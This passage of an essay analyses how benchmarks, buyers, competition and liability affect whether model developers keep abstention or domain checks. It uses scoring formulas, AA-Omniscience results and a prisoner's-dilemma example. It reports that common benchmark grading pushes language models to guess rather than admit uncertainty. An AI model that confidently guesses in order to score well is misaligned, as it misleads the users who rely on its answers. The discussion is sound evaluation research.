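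The way these benchmarks score answers is documented, but it is less certain that the scoring makes developers train their models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, but they don't test the claim by training one model under each kind of grading. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which decides what to reward when it trains its models, so a benchmark can put pressure on the company but can't dictate that decision. The link is most direct when a developer also trains on a benchmark's questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, in which any response without the right number earns nothing, so an honest "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer.

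Both papers are about language models that choose whether to answer, not about separate domain checks. The arithmetic is the same for a domain check, because the grader receives only a missing answer and not the reason for it.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that does deduct points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and software to 36 language models. They told each model to answer only if it was confident, and that abstaining was better than being wrong. The score is

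100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/all questions,

which sets c to 1. Only three models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored exactly zero and come fourth.

The model with the most right answers did not have the highest score in any of the four versions of the results in the next table. The second row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page as it stood earlier in 2026, the third from Artificial Analysis' results before it revised the questions, and the last from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

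| Results | Most right answers | Highest score after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| Earlier in 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| Before the October 2026 revision | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| October 2026, revised questions | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

The penalty did not always matter much. In the third row, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, just one point behind the leader.

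In other cases, a small penalty was enough to change the order. In 2025 GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% wrongly, while Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and about 31% wrongly. GPT-5 had 3 percentage points more right answers but about 18 points more wrong ones, so Claude 4.1 Opus scores higher if c, the penalty for each wrong answer, is above about 0.17. On the revised questions, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on about 22%. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%, so it scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 if c is above about 0.5.

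These break-even points are far below model B's, which was 2. Chow's rule explains why. The model would have been right on two-thirds of the inputs that B declined. Only about one in seven of GPT-5's net extra answers was right, and about one in three of Claude Fable's, so a small penalty for wrong answers was enough for these extra answers to lower the models' scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution, though, because the models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly.

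A model that is too cautious also loses under this scoring. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised questions, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get right. But Argon was not among the top three scorers, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. By the same arithmetic, it would overtake Gemini 4 Carbon only if c were at least about 4.

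*Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that mixes questions a model should answer with questions it should decline, found something similar among smaller models. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered, and its overall reliability score was 0.47. Qwen3.5-9B declined only 92% of the questions it should have declined and 6% of the others, and scored 0.57. Even a benchmark that gives credit for abstaining can rank a model lower for declining many questions it should answer.

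### What buyers can see

A domain check helps only on unfamiliar inputs, so a buyer may not notice its value. Suppose a buyer tests two models on 1,000 inputs that all lie inside the domain. Model A, which has no check, gets 950 right, or 95%. Model B, which has one, abstains on 50 and gets about 903 of the others right, which is 95% of its answers but only 90% of all inputs. A buyer with only this test has no reason to choose B.

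A test on familiar data could still help the buyer if it showed which model would do best on unfamiliar data. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, using 14 kinds of model and eight sets of molecules. They created unfamiliar test data in ten ways and measured how strongly the models' performance on it correlated with their performance on familiar data.

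A common method, the scaffold split, puts molecules with different core structures in the training and test sets. The correlation between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data was about 0.9 with scaffold splits but about 0.4 with cluster splits, like those Hosni and colleagues used. This is probably because molecules with different cores can still be alike in most other ways. Fooladi and colleagues found that models did nearly as well on scaffold splits as on random ones, so scaffold splits may not be a hard test of performance on unfamiliar data.

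If performance on familiar data and performance on unfamiliar data follow a joint normal distribution, a buyer who picks the better of two models on familiar data also gets the better one on unfamiliar data 86% of the time when the correlation is 0.9. When the correlation is 0.4, this falls to 63%, compared with 50% for a random pick.

A model can be much less accurate on unfamiliar molecules than a buyer would guess from its results on familiar ones. *BOOM* (2025) tested over 150 combinations of models and chemical prediction tasks, and even the best model's average error was three times as high on unfamiliar molecules as on familiar ones.

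Both studies show that familiar test data can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but neither covered buyers or domain checks, so it is only an inference that buyers undervalue checks as a result. Some buyers test models on their own data, and a drug company that regularly measures new compounds would soon see the difference.

### Firms that compete

Competition can make a company drop a check that it would keep if it had no rivals. If each of the two companies in the earlier example pays 60% of the error costs, an error costs it 3. For every 1,000 inputs, a company then gains 520 from model A and 590 from model B, so it would choose B if it had the market to itself.

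Suppose the two companies share a market of 2,000 inputs. If both sell the same model, each gets 1,000. If only one sells model A, buyers who look just at the share of inputs answered correctly switch to it, and its seller gets 1,200. The table shows what a company gains in each case.

| | Rival sells A | Rival sells B |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells A | 520 | 624 |
| Company sells B | 472 | 590 |

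Each company earns more by selling A, whatever its rival does. Both therefore sell A and earn 520 each, although each would earn 590 if both sold B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here if at least about 14% of a company's customers would move to the rival. If only 5% would move, both companies would keep the check.

A race to release a product first can have the same structure. Building and testing a check takes time, and the delay may lose a company the customers who buy whatever comes out first. If a serious failure by one company would also harm its rivals, each company bears only part of the harm it risks, so it has even less incentive to take care.

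This model uses invented numbers, so it shows that competition could remove a useful check, not that it has. More detailed theories of competing predictors don't address the question directly either. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, study companies that try to win as many users as possible. Each user picks a company whose prediction is right for them. In one example, three companies answer a yes-or-no question, and the right answer is "yes" for 60% of users.

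If the companies know nothing about individual users, two of them answer "yes" to everyone and the third answers "no", because that wins it 40% of users instead of a third. Every user can then find a company that is right. Suppose that better data let the companies divide users into two equal groups, one in which 40% of the right answers are "yes" and one in which 80% are. A single company with these data would be wrong on 30% of users instead of 40%. But with three companies, all of them now answer "yes" in the second group, because answering "no" would win only 20% of it. Users as a whole are worse off than before the data improved, because the users in this group whose right answer is "no", who make up 10% of all users, can no longer get it from any company.

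Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations where competing classifiers labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Their model has no option to abstain, but we can add one to the example. If users prefer no answer to a wrong one, a company that abstains in the second group while the others answer "yes" wins the 20% of users for whom the others are wrong. It would win a third by answering "yes" too.

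In the model, users can tell which company is right for them. That is plausible for music recommendations, but a patient usually can't tell which of three diagnoses is correct. Users who can't tell may care more about reputation, which could help a careful company.

*Markets for Models* (2025) analyses firms that sell prediction models. In one case, a firm already in the market chooses a model with more systematic error than would be best for a monopolist, because this deters a rival from entering. This shows that the most profitable model need not be the most useful one. The paper is not about domain checks, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

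### Why the careful model may win

The case for B is strongest where errors are expensive. If c is 9, B scores 290 and A scores −200, so a buyer would be better off with no model than with A. A buyer who knows this will pay more for B, however well A does on a public benchmark. Liability also gives the seller a reason to prefer B, because the seller must compensate people harmed by the model's errors.

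Repeat customers may also favour B. Suppose each customer asks 20 questions a year, and one error in four and one abstention in 20 make a customer leave. After a year, A keeps 54% of its customers and B keeps 63%. In general, B keeps more customers than A if an error is more than three times as likely as an abstention to make a customer leave.

But customers notice every abstention and may never find out about an error. If they noticed only one error in five, A would keep 89% of its customers and B 77%. Reputation therefore protects a careful company best when customers discover errors quickly, as drivers do when a navigation system sends them down a closed road, and does little to protect a company that predicts whether patients will develop cancer within six years.

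The AI researcher Critch gives another reason to doubt that competition discourages this kind of work. In a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Critch writes that companies need AI systems to be robust in changing conditions before they can put them into products, so commercial incentives already push strongly for progress on robustness and the field is unlikely to be neglected. The papers Critch recommends include the 2016 paper that introduced the maximum softmax probability as a check and the paper that introduced ODIN.

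Critch thinks the main effect of better robustness is that companies deploy more AI systems sooner, and so does not regard this as good news for safety. Suppose a company will release a product only if at most 7% of its answers are wrong. It can't release A, which lacks the check and is wrong 12% of the time, but it can release B, which has the check and is wrong 6.3% of the time. For every 1,000 inputs, B gives 740 right answers and 50 wrong ones, whereas without the check there would be no product and no errors.

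This argument depends on how companies decide when to release a product. If they wait for a fixed level of reliability, a better check mostly leads to an earlier release. If they would have released A anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to release its own product, adding the check cuts the errors from 120 to 50. Companies may also weigh reliability against speed and price, in which case better checks would lead to both an earlier release and a safer product. Critch was also writing about risks to humanity as a whole, and releasing a very powerful AI system earlier is different from releasing an accurate toxicity model earlier.

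Making a model more robust can also reduce the value of a domain check. If a better model answered 80% of the outside inputs correctly instead of 60%, B's check would give up 174 right answers to avoid 36 errors. For B to win, an error would then have to cost more than 4.8 times what a right answer is worth. A company that invests in robustness therefore has less reason to add a check, except where errors are very costly.

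### What would reverse the ranking

B can win on a benchmark that deducts points for errors, but how large the deduction must be depends on how many test inputs lie outside the domain.

| Share of test inputs outside | B wins if c exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 |
| 1% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 |

With a penalty of 3, B would be ahead in a test with 20% outside inputs but behind in one with 5%. Benchmark designers who want to reward checks therefore need to add unfamiliar inputs as well as penalties, though not so many that the test no longer resembles ordinary use.

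Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because an error loses t/(1 − t) points. This applies Chow's rule in reverse, choosing the threshold t first and then setting the penalty c = t/(1 − t) that makes t the break-even confidence. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want to add such instructions to the established benchmarks, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

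Stating the penalty helps B in particular, because its check can be switched on or off to suit. If errors carry no penalty, B can answer all 1,000 inputs with the check off and get the same 880 right answers as A. If the penalty is 5 points per error, B can beat A by 210 points with the check on. If the penalty is unstated, the setting has to be chosen without knowing which will score higher.

A new scoring rule changes what companies can advertise, but it does not make them pay for harm. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes benchmark reform from the decision to deploy a product, where medical or legal errors have real costs. Liability affects that decision directly. If c is 5, the company prefers B once its share of the error costs rises from 30% to above 40%. If each abstention also costs the company 0.5, its share must exceed 70%.

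Too much liability can cause the opposite problem. If a company captures only 20% of the value of its right answers but pays for all of its errors, each error costs it 25 times what it earns from a right answer. Under Chow's rule, it should then answer only when it is more than 96% sure. The model is right on only 95% of inside inputs, so the company would withdraw it altogether, and everyone would lose the 490 points that B could have provided.

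Buyers can also change the ranking through their contracts. A hospital could require a system to answer at least 75% of inputs and get at most 7% of those answers wrong. B meets both conditions, with 79% and 6.3%, but A fails the second. Without the minimum coverage, a seller could meet the error limit by answering only the easiest inputs. The hospital would have to test the systems on its own cases, including unusual ones. Fooladi and colleagues similarly advise choosing and evaluating models on data that match the intended use. If the right answers become known later, a buyer could instead pay 1 dollar for each right answer and deduct 3 for each wrong one. B would then earn 590 dollars and A 520.

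A developer can also keep the check and avoid most of the disadvantage by showing the flagged answers with a warning instead of withholding them. A benchmark that counts right answers would then credit the product with all 880, while a careful user could ignore the 210 flagged answers and get B's error rate. This resembles the warning light that Elton proposed. It works only if users act on the warnings. If alarm fatigue leads them to ignore the warnings, they get the same 120 errors as with model A.
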